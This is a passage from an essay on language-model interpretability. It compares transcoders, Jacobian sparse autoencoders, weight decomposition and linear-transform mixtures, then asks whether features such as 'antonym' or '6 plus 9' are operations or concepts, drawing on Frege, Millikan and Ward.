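| Weight decomposition | A piece of one of the model's own weight matrices | Part of what that matrix does |
| Mixture of linear transforms | A condition and a matrix | A direction that depends on the input |

### Transcoders

The link between an autoencoder feature before an MLP and one after it changes from prompt to prompt, because it passes through the MLP's nonlinear units. Replacing the MLP with a transcoder gives the link a fixed weight. Dunefsky and colleagues used these weights to interpret features without reading the text that activates them. In one case, they worked out from the circuit alone that a GPT-2 small feature fires on semicolons in parenthetical citations, then confirmed this by checking the text.

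"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" also studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. It compares transcoder features with ordinary neurons in the layer 10 MLP by keeping only a few of either and setting the rest to zero. With fewer than 24 units kept, the transcoder did better. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance, apparently because that feature raises the scores of all years about equally.

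A transcoder gives a simpler account of the routine than neurons do, but each of its features can write only one direction. An operation with many possible answers therefore has to be spread over many features, each covering a narrow set of cases. Along with the pressure for sparsity, this is a reason to expect features like "_6 + _9" from a transcoder.

### Sparse connections

An ordinary autoencoder has no incentive to choose features with simple connections to one another. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two autoencoders together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, and penalise the connections between them. The strength of a connection is a derivative:

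J(i, j) = change in output feature i per unit change in input feature j

The table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. Training minimises

L = reconstruction error on both sides + (λ/k²) × sum of all |J(i, j)|

where λ sets the size of the penalty and k is the number of features active on each side. In the main experiments k is 32, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections matter at any token.

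A derivative only describes small changes, so the team tested larger ones by lowering input features, whose median value was 2.5, by 1 in one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs of features, the derivative almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature. The method also found much sparser connections in trained models than in copies with random weights, so the sparsity partly reflects what the models have learned.

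A task and an operand can interact even if the MLP is this close to linear. Suppose that an output feature equals task × operand. For any fixed task, the output is linear in the operand, but the slope is 0 when the task is absent and 1 when it is present. An operation in these connections should therefore appear as a feature that changes the strength of other connections. An antonym feature, for example, should strengthen the connection from "hot" to "cold" and the one from "big" to "small".

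Farnik and colleagues tried to interpret the strongest connections but found the problem subtle and left it for later work. Their method also covers only one MLP at a time and leaves out attention. Sparse connections also don't guarantee the right features. A LessWrong post on a related method, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, reports cases where feature splitting kept the autoencoders from finding the direction that mattered for the computation.

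### Splitting the weights

Weight decomposition begins with the model's parameters instead of its activity. The usual version splits every weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads from the direction V and writes to the direction U, like a transcoder feature without a threshold, but it is part of the model's own matrix rather than of an imitation. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces.

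Braun and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach with pieces as large as the whole network, which made it very expensive. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, switched to rank-one pieces and a new way of deciding which ones an input needs:

1. For every input, small networks give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between its g and 1.
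3. Training keeps the model's output the same under these multiplications while pushing every g towards 0.

A piece can have an importance of 0 only if the output stays intact when the piece is fully or partly removed, in any combination with other unimportant pieces.

They tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network squeezes five inputs through two dimensions. The method had 20 pieces available for it and used five, one for each input. These pointed in the right directions and had 99% of the right length on average, compared with about 90% for the earlier method. When the researchers inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the network, the method used only two pieces for the matrix, whereas a transcoder with a larger dictionary could keep splitting the same map into narrower features.

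The two methods gave different results on another toy network, in which 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions. Both found 100 pieces in the weights leading into the neurons. In the weights leading out, the earlier method found 100 separate pieces, while the new one found 50 that always act together and so amount to a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think the earlier result was wrong because it relied on a poor choice of how many pieces can be active at once. Results from methods that work with weights therefore still depend on the researcher's choices.

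Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposing a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. The model used about 10,000 of them, with an average of 205 at each token. The new method also includes an adversarial search for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage.

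This is meant to rule out a decomposition that merely memorises the data. Such a decomposition could have one piece for each training example, built to reproduce the model's output on that example and marked as unimportant on all others. The output would be perfect with only the important piece switched on. But the method also requires the right output when any of the unimportant pieces are switched on, and those pieces would make it wrong.

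The requirement seems to work. When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the number in the main decomposition, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time (counted differently from the figure above). The number of transcoder features in use, by contrast, grew roughly in line with dictionary size. So the method may be better than a transcoder for finding out how many parts an operation has.

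The decomposition is still rough. With only the important pieces left on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after using 8–12% of its training compute. An adversary given 320 steps instead of 20 can also wreck the output by removing pieces that should not matter.

### Splitting attention

Weight decomposition can also split up attention, which matters because antonym features seem to act mainly by redirecting attention heads, out of sight of attribution graphs. Leaving aside a correction for the distance between tokens, a head's attention score from a token with state x to one with state y is a sum over pairs of pieces:

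score = sum of (V_q · x)(U_q · U_k)(V_k · y)

where q is a piece of the query matrix and k a piece of the key matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues found one pair in layer 1 that is active at nearly every token and directs attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing its query piece greatly reduced that attention, whereas removing other query pieces had little effect.

On an antonym prompt, the same formula could show whether an antonym vector activates a query piece that matches a key piece on the operand. That would explain how the model finds "hot", but not how it turns "hot" into "cold". If the second step happens in an MLP, it depends on how the pieces interact at the neurons. The team has only preliminary results on those interactions, and they say their graphs do not yet explain the model's full computation.

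### Units that are maps

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, come closest to giving an operation a unit of its own. They replace an MLP with

f(x) = φ(e₁ · x − b₁) U₁V₁x + φ(e₂ · x − b₂) U₂V₂x + …

The first factor in each term, φ(e · x − b), determines whether the unit is active, as in a transcoder. But the unit then multiplies the state by the matrix UV, so what it outputs varies with the state. A single unit could map France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo, with the first factor selecting the operation and the matrix performing it.

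The matrices range from rank 32 to rank 512. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active units than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The largest of these transcoders had around 10 million features. Counting active units favors the mixtures, because one active matrix of rank 512 can do far more than one active transcoder feature. In a different model, the mixtures also responded more like the original MLP to small changes in the input. Part of this advantage also comes from the design, because the number of active features limits how many independent directions a transcoder can respond to.

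Lindsey and colleagues use Haiku's addition features as an example of what transcoders get wrong. They say the lookup table description is accurate in a sense, but misses structure and would need an astronomical number of features to cover everything a model does. Their criticism has some credibility because Lindsey also led the study that found the antonym circuit with a transcoder.

The method allows for units that hold an operation, but it is less clear that the new units do. The team reports that some perform interpretable computations, but many connections pass through units that respond to words like "is" or "Assistant". In one case, a "France" feature activates a "Paris" feature through a "France" unit rather than the "capital of" unit one would have hoped for.

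### One computation, several descriptions

All of this assumes that there are true parts to find. A toy network that circulates among interpretability researchers casts some doubt on that. It sorts pictures into red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. Suppose that it stores redness r (1 for red, −1 for blue) and cubeness c (1 for a cube, −1 for an egg), and computes the score of each name from them:

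| Picture | "Red cube": r + c | "Red egg": r − c | "Blue cube": c − r | "Blue egg": −r − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Red egg | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Blue cube | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blue egg | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The natural description of the network has two features, redness and cubeness. Four features, one for each kind of object, would give exactly the same table if each added 2 to the score of its own name and subtracted 2 from the score of its opposite. With only 20 pictures to explain, 20 features that each respond to one picture would also work. As a sparse dictionary grows, it may well learn the second or third description, for the same reason that it would split a dial into separate digits.

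On this argument, features lie on a spectrum. At one end they memorise single inputs, in the middle they divide inputs into cases, and at the other end they are the parts the network actually computes with. Features that divide inputs into cases can still be useful, just as a programmer can test one input of each kind instead of every possible input.

The weights don't settle the matter either, because they can be split in more than one way. The map from r and c to the four scores splits into one piece that depends on r and one that depends on c, and every picture uses both. It also splits into a piece that depends on r + c, which separates "red cube" from "blue egg", and a piece that depends on r − c, which separates "red egg" from "blue cube". For a red cube, r − c is zero, so only the first piece contributes. The other pictures also use only one piece each, so a method that rewards using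 few pieces would produce this split rather than the one into redness and cubeness.

Bushnaq and colleagues also saw pieces in practice that took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. They added a penalty to break such pieces up, but it couldn't help in the toy network, because a red cube and a blue egg are exact opposites there. Any linear piece that responds to one also responds to the other.

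One description could fit the rest of the network better. If another layer has to identify the object's colour, a redness feature gives the answer directly, while the object features need two entries for red and two for blue. The choice then depends on how well each description accounts for everything the model does with its features, which a study of a single task can't show.

GPT-2 small's way of choosing an end year later than a war's starting year is a real example. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a cross-layer transcoder to the same task and found features that behave differently. One of the most influential promotes years above 60 with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the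 war began in 1790. Another affects the scores only when the starting year is between 06 and 14, and it promotes years from about 10 to 30.

The first feature helps without comparing anything, because a late year is a good guess after most starting years. The second is one case in what may be a long list. Neither encodes "greater than" alone, although together with others they could produce the behaviour. (The comparison is slightly unfair to the transcoder, because Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt about 1711.)

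Researchers may need several attempts to identify the actual steps of a network's computation, even when they can inspect every weight. In a small network trained on modular addition, they first concluded that the MLP multiplies sines and cosines. A later proposal was that it does this by subtracting one approximate square from another. The current account is that it approximates an integral. All three accounts describe the same output but different ways of computing it.

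### What a selector can still explain

Even if the objection is right and an antonym vector only selects an operation that the weights carry out, the vector can still be a useful unit of explanation if it reliably triggers one mapping, works on inputs that weren't used to find it, and can be swapped for another selector with the expected result. Similarly, someone who knows that a program calls "sort" can predict its output without knowing which sorting method it uses.

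The evidence partly meets these conditions. Function vectors work on new words, though far from always. Swapping Haiku's antonym features for synonym features had the expected effect, but only with amplification and on a single word.

A selector does little to explain failures. GPT-J's vector for capitals works far more often than its past-tense vector, and the vectors don't show why. The cause could be how the researchers built the vector or how the weights respond to it. Suppressing a selector also leaves the routine in place, and a different vector might still trigger it. A lasting change requires editing the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues did this by rewriting the output direction of a single piece, which changed the emoticons their model predicts.

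But the weights may not contain a general routine. In the four-unit network described earlier, they hold only a separate entry for each pair of word and task. If real models store antonyms this way, the entries for "hot" and "big" share only the vector that switches them on. That vector would then be the best candidate in the model for a representation of "antonym".

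## Are operation features a separate kind, or concepts seen from the output side?

A feature labelled "antonym" may differ in kind from one labelled "French", or the two labels may describe similar things from different sides. Researchers' labels and methods suggest four views:

1. **The property view.** Every feature reports something about the input. "Antonym" is short for "an antonym is called for here".
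2. **The separate-class view.** Some features perform operations, and these form a type of their own.
3. **The two-sided view.** Every feature has a condition that activates it and an effect on what follows. A label names one side or the other.
4. **The use view.** A feature has no role of its own. A circuit gives it one, and another circuit could give it a different one.

Five cases from earlier sections make a reasonable test: the antonym function vector, "add something ending in 9", "6 plus 9", "say a capital" and the planned word "rabbit".

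### "An antonym is called for here"

Anyone who names a feature after the text that activates it implicitly uses the property view. A simple argument for this view is that the model computes every feature's activity from the text, so some property of the text must hold whenever the feature fires, even if that property is awkward to state.

Some "say X" features can be understood fairly well as concepts. Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that promotes the names of many sports. It often fires where a sport would fit but the next word is something else. "A sport would fit here" describes the feature at least as well as "say a sport".

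The view can also account for interventions. If a researcher injects the antonym vector after "hot", the model outputs "cold" even though nothing in the text calls for an antonym. A defender can reply that the vector now falsely represents the text as calling for one, and that later layers respond as they would if this were true. Similarly, the planned "rabbit" could represent "this line ends in 'rabbit'".

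This kind of translation is nearly always possible in a language model, because the model's output is an estimate of what comes next. For example, "say Austin" and "the next word is probably Austin" describe the same change in the output scores.

Knowing when a feature fires doesn't tell us what it does. The description "a year is likely here" can fit a neuron that raises the scores of years or one that lowers them, as with GPT-2's suppression neurons. Similarly, "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" accurately describes when the "6 plus 9" feature fires, but it omits that the answer ends in 5. One could relabel the feature "a number ending in 5 is called for", but that label relies on evidence about the output, so using it means giving up the claim that the input is enough to describe the feature.

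### The published list of feature types

*Circuit Tracing* gives the clearest statement of the view that operation features are a separate kind, in a list where Ameisen and colleagues sort the features they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model into five types.

| Type | Example | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Input features, for low-level properties of text | A specific word or phrase | Early layers |
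| Features for more abstract properties of the context | The danger of mixing common cleaning chemicals | Middle and later layers |
| Features that perform functions | "Add 9", which makes the model output a number nine greater than another number in the context | Middle and later layers |
| Output features, which promote particular tokens or categories of tokens | "Say a capital", which promotes the names of US state capitals | Late layers |
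| Polysemantic features, with several unrelated meanings | A feature active on "rhythm", on Michael Jordan and on other things | Early layers especially |

(The fourth row supports the earlier suggestion that "say a capital" favours state capitals over cities like Paris and Tokyo.)

The team calls this a very coarse sorting, so it would be unfair to read it as a theory. It also uses more than one criterion, defining input and context features by what activates them, function and output features by what they do, and polysemantic features by how many things they respond to. A single feature could easily belong in two rows.

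The small model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with a probability of 65%. One path to the answer runs through "say a sport". Another runs from features for Michael Jordan to a group that the team labels "basketball discussion", which favours basketball over football. This group belongs among the context features by its label but among the output features by its effect, and suppressing it had a large effect on the answer. Even the label "say basketball" would not quite fit every member, because one of them slightly lowers the scores of all the sports in the graph, though it lowers football's by nearly four times as much as basketball's.

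"Add 9" raises a similar problem. The list defines it by its effect. The team's detailed classification of addition features has one axis for the condition and another for "computational role", but they assigned the roles from the shapes of the operand plots, which show only when a feature fires. Other evidence, such as the weights between features, then supported the role names.

A stricter version of the separate-class view would count a feature as an operation only if its effect depends on the operand. This excludes "say Austin" and includes the antonym vector, at least when the vector does more than boost likely answers. But "Texas" and "say a capital" both pass this test, so it can show that two features interact but not which one is the operation.

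### Functions and objects

A distinction the logician Gottlob Frege drew in an 1891 lecture could help. He divided the phrase "the capital of the German Empire" into two parts. "The German Empire" names an object and is complete in itself. "The capital of" has an empty place and stands for a function, which gives a value only when an object fills that place. If the object is the German Empire, the value is Berlin.

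This restores some of the missing asymmetry, since France fills the gap in "the capital of" and not the other way round. Antonyms have a similar asymmetry in practice. The opposite of "hot" is another word, so a model could take it as the next operand and find its opposite. The answer is therefore the same kind of thing as the operand, and a different kind of thing from the operation. Addition has no such asymmetry, because 36, 59 and 95 are all numbers. On this test, there is a stronger case for calling "antonym" an operation than "add something ending in 9".

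The comparison fails in two places. First, Frege counted concepts as functions too. "( ) is French" has an empty place, and filling it gives the value true or false. Features for properties fit this description well. Ameisen and colleagues say that an operand plot completely describes a feature as a function, because it gives the feature's activity for every pair of operands.

So Frege groups concepts with operations and separates both from objects like France. Concepts and operations differ in the kind of value they give, since "is French" gives a yes or no and "the capital of" gives a thing. Gemma's two kinds of antonym feature differ in roughly this way. The detector responds to whether a word is the opposite of an earlier one, while the executor helps to produce the opposite.

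The other problem is that nothing in the antonym vector marks a gap for a word to fill. "Antonym" and "hot" are both directions in the same residual stream. Frege met a related difficulty in ordinary language. The phrase "the concept *horse*" looks like the name of an object, but he held that a concept is a function and that no function is an object. A function vector may be closer to a name for an operation than to the operation itself, which is the earlier distinction between a selector and the routine it selects.

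### A condition and an effect

The two-sided view fits the design of a transcoder, where every feature has a condition for activating, set by its encoder direction, and an effect, set by its decoder direction. The label "6 plus 9" describes a feature by its condition and "say Austin" describes one by its effect, but each feature has both.

Philosophers have a similar idea about animal signals and human thoughts. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. When the list and the purchases don't match, the mistake is in the purchases if it is a shopping list and in the list if it is an inventory. Millikan calls representations like the shopping list directive and those like the inventory descriptive.

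She argues that some representations describe and direct at once. When a hen finds food, her call brings her chicks running. The call both describes ("here's food now") and directs ("come here now and eat"). It leads straight to the action, presumably without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and inferring that they should go.

The "6 plus 9" feature is a bit like the hen's call. It represents something about the operands and promotes something else, numbers that end in 5. "Say Austin" is more like an intention, which Millikan thinks is probably another example of a representation that both describes and directs. An intention to go out tonight directs what someone does and also describes their evening, so that they can plan around it. In this case, what it describes is the same as what it directs. Likewise, "say Austin" can both predict that "Austin"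 comes next and push the model towards saying it.

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that Millikan's claim about simple representations, combined with the core of teleosemantics (the family of theories that explain content by biological function), implies that all representations are two-sided. He treats this as a difficulty because it undermines one of the main reasons for introducing two-sided representations. The two-sided view of features has a similar weakness. If every feature has a condition and an effect, having both does not distinguish an antonym feature from any other.

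Millikan thinks that purely descriptive and purely directive representations are later and more sophisticated than representations that do both, because they are useless alone. Facts and goals have to be combined before they can lead to action. Similarly, Haiku has to combine "Texas" and "say a capital" to arrive at "Austin".

On this reading, properties and operations are distinct in the middle of the model, where features depend on one another, but not near the output. This is an argument for a version of the view that operation features are a separate class, though it makes "say a capital" an instruction rather than a function with a missing input.

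The analogy is limited because Millikan's theory depends on history. A representation's purpose depends on which effects of earlier ones explain why creatures, or speakers, kept producing them. Training is a rough substitute for that history. If "say Austin" fires and the training text continues with "Houston", training adjusts the weights to make that mismatch less likely, much as someone would correct an inventory that misstated what was in a bag. When the model is writing its own text, there is no existing next word for the feature to match, and the feature works more like a shopping list.

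A function vector has no such history. Training may have shaped each contributing head for a purpose, but it can't have shaped the sum that researchers inject. The vector also has no encoder direction, so in the two-sided view its condition has to come from those heads.

The effect of an operation feature is also hard to write down. An antonym feature has a different effect for each operand, and a label like "promotes opposites" doesn't show whether the feature makes the right opposite more likely each time.

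### One feature, two uses

On the use view, whether a feature represents a concept or an operation depends on how the model uses it. Similarly, the same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory, depending on how someone uses it.

The best evidence that operation features are concepts seen from the output side comes from planned words, since the same "green" feature can stand for a word already in the text or for one still to come. Millikan mentions something comparable in monkeys, whose premotor cortex contains cells that fire both when the animal is about to grasp food in a certain way and when it sees another monkey do so.

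Ameisen and colleagues also group features by their use in a given prompt. In the acronym example, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The team treats them as one unit because all that matters for this prompt is that the word starts with D. If the prompt had asked for a synonym, other shared properties would have mattered instead of the first letter.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the researcher decides which shared property counts. The team says its grouping depends on the claim it wants to make about the mechanism, and that no automatic method it tried could cover every case. The group for Michael Jordan includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The interventions on whole groups are very important because readers have to trust that the researchers didn't choose groups to suit the story.

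An extreme version of the use view also predicts more variety than researchers find. For instance, the feature for Arabic script seems to have much the same role wherever it is active.

A more moderate version would ask what a feature can do across many circumstances. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, offers such a test for states that shape behaviour. Ward starts from a requirement shared by many philosophers, including Nicholas Shea, that calling a state a representation should help to explain what the system does. The label isn't needed for a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract. The cell does the same thing each time, so it is enough to say that one event causes the other. Ward calls such a state a trigger.

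By contrast, an intention to get the last ingredient for dinner could lead someone to a shop, a neighbour's door or their own garden, depending on the circumstances. Ward proposes that a state with directive content must be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, even if it never has to. It must also contribute to that outcome specifically, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome.

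By this test, the planned "rabbit" seems to direct the model in the full sense. The outcome is a line that ends with "rabbit", and the model can write many different lines that do. Replacing "rabbit" with "green" also changes the outcome in a specific way. A late feature that only raises the score of the token "dag" is more like the nerve cell.

The other cases are harder to judge, because Ward allows outcomes and behaviours at any level of detail. If the outcome is "the answer is an opposite", the antonym vector produces it through many different words, such as "cold" and "small". But a vector that boosts every capital city also produces its outcome, "the answer is a capital", through "Paris", "Tokyo" and so on. An animal that fails to grasp a slippery object can adjust its grip, so the movement is easy to tell apart from the result, but when a model answers in a single token, the behaviour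 and the outcome are the same event under two descriptions. Ward's test therefore works best for plans, which play out over several words, and it can't replace the question of whether a feature's effect depends on the operand.

### The five cases compared

| Case | What activates it | What it does | Does its effect depend on the operand? | Which view handles it best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym function vector | Nothing does when a researcher injects it; the heads behind it write it after examples of antonyms | Makes the model give an opposite | Yes in part, though some of the effect may be a general boost to likely answers | Separate class |
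| "Add something ending in 9" | A sum with an operand that ends in 9 | Feeds lookup table features that involve a 9 | Yes, but the same is true of "ends in 6" | Two-sided |
| "6 plus 9" | One number that ends in 6 and another that ends in 9 | Promotes results that end in 5 | No, because its condition already fixes both last digits | Two-sided |
| "Say a capital" | Wording that calls for a capital | Promotes capitals and helps to activate the "say" feature for one of them | Probably, through later features that combine it with the state | Two-sided, with the property view close behind |
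| Planned "rabbit" | The word itself, or a line break before a line that could end with it | Shapes the line and helps to activate "say rabbit" | It supplies an item for other features to use | Use |

The property view can describe all five cases, but only if we treat the function vector as a false description of the context and leave out what the "6 plus 9" feature promotes. The view works best for "say a capital", because the property "a capital would fit here" covers both when the feature fires and most of what it does.

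The separate-class view is better only for the antonym vector. Adding that one vector produces many different answers, which is the main reason it is interesting, and an account that mentions only a condition and a fixed effect would miss this. But the evidence comes from experiments with a vector that researchers built. Nobody has shown the same effect for a single antonym feature, since Lindsey's team swapped groups of features and Hoang's team didn't check whether the changes matched the right answers.

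For the two arithmetic features, it helps to know both what activates them and what effect they have. Whether to call them operations or concepts is then mostly a question of naming. "6 plus 9" is a good example because its condition and effect are both simple, and neither could be guessed from the other without knowing how to add. The use view also helps here. The 5 is part of the answer in an ordinary sum and part of a year in a journal citation. The feature makes the same contribution in both cases, but later features use it differently.

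### Labels, tests and catalogues

The choice of view affects what researchers write down and what they check. Take the antonym executor in Gemma.

| View | Label | Test of the label | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | "An opposite is about to appear" | Predict where the feature is active in new text | What it does there |
| Separate class | "The opposite of" | Amplify it with several operands and check that each one's own opposite gains most | Whether the model relies on it in ordinary text |
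| Two-sided | "Active just before an opposite; promotes opposites" | Test when it fires and what it promotes, and compare the two | Whether it promotes the right opposite for each operand |
| Use | "Selects the opposite at the end of this prompt" | Change it at one position and watch the features that read it | Whether it has the same role in other prompts |

Automatic interpretability scores for features often test only the first kind of label. Ameisen and colleagues use two such scores, both with Claude as the judge. In one, Claude sees the text that most activates each of two features and must say which feature a new piece of text belongs to. In the other, it sees two prompts that differ in one important respect, along with information about a feature that is active on only one of them, and must say which prompt that is.

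Both scores measure how well Claude can tell when a feature is active, so neither would fall much if every account of what the features do were wrong. By these measures, features from cross-layer transcoders are easier to interpret than those from ordinary transcoders, and both are easier to interpret than neurons. This ranking is based on when features are active, and it could be different if it were based on their effects.

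The limits of the first kind of label also matter for anyone who wants to catalogue everything a model represents. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features, far too many to label by hand, and automatic labels tend to come from activating text. A catalogue built from such labels would be wrong in several places.

A catalogue of concepts would give misleading entries to features that suppress tokens. Ameisen and colleagues describe one such feature, which fires on the first letter of various strings of capitals that don't seem to be acronyms. The examples have little else in common, so the catalogue would probably list the feature under capital letters. The team could suggest the label "suppressing acronyms" only because the tokens that the feature most suppresses look like parts of acronyms.

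The catalogue would include operations, but they would be hard to find. The antonym executor and the antonym detector both fire on phrases that contrast two things, with the detector firing one word later. If features were named from a short summary of the text they fire on, these two might well get the same name. Someone who wanted to stop a model from giving opposites could then suppress the detector by mistake, which would presumably have little effect on a prompt that asks for an opposite without giving examples.

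The entry for "rabbit" would be correct, but it wouldn't mention that the feature can also determine how a line of verse ends. Someone looking for signs of planning would have no reason to open the entry.

A list of single features also omits how they interact. Even if "Texas" and "say a capital" both had perfect entries, a reader would not learn that the two together lead to "say Austin". If most operations in a model work that way, much of what a catalogue would need to record is how features combine.
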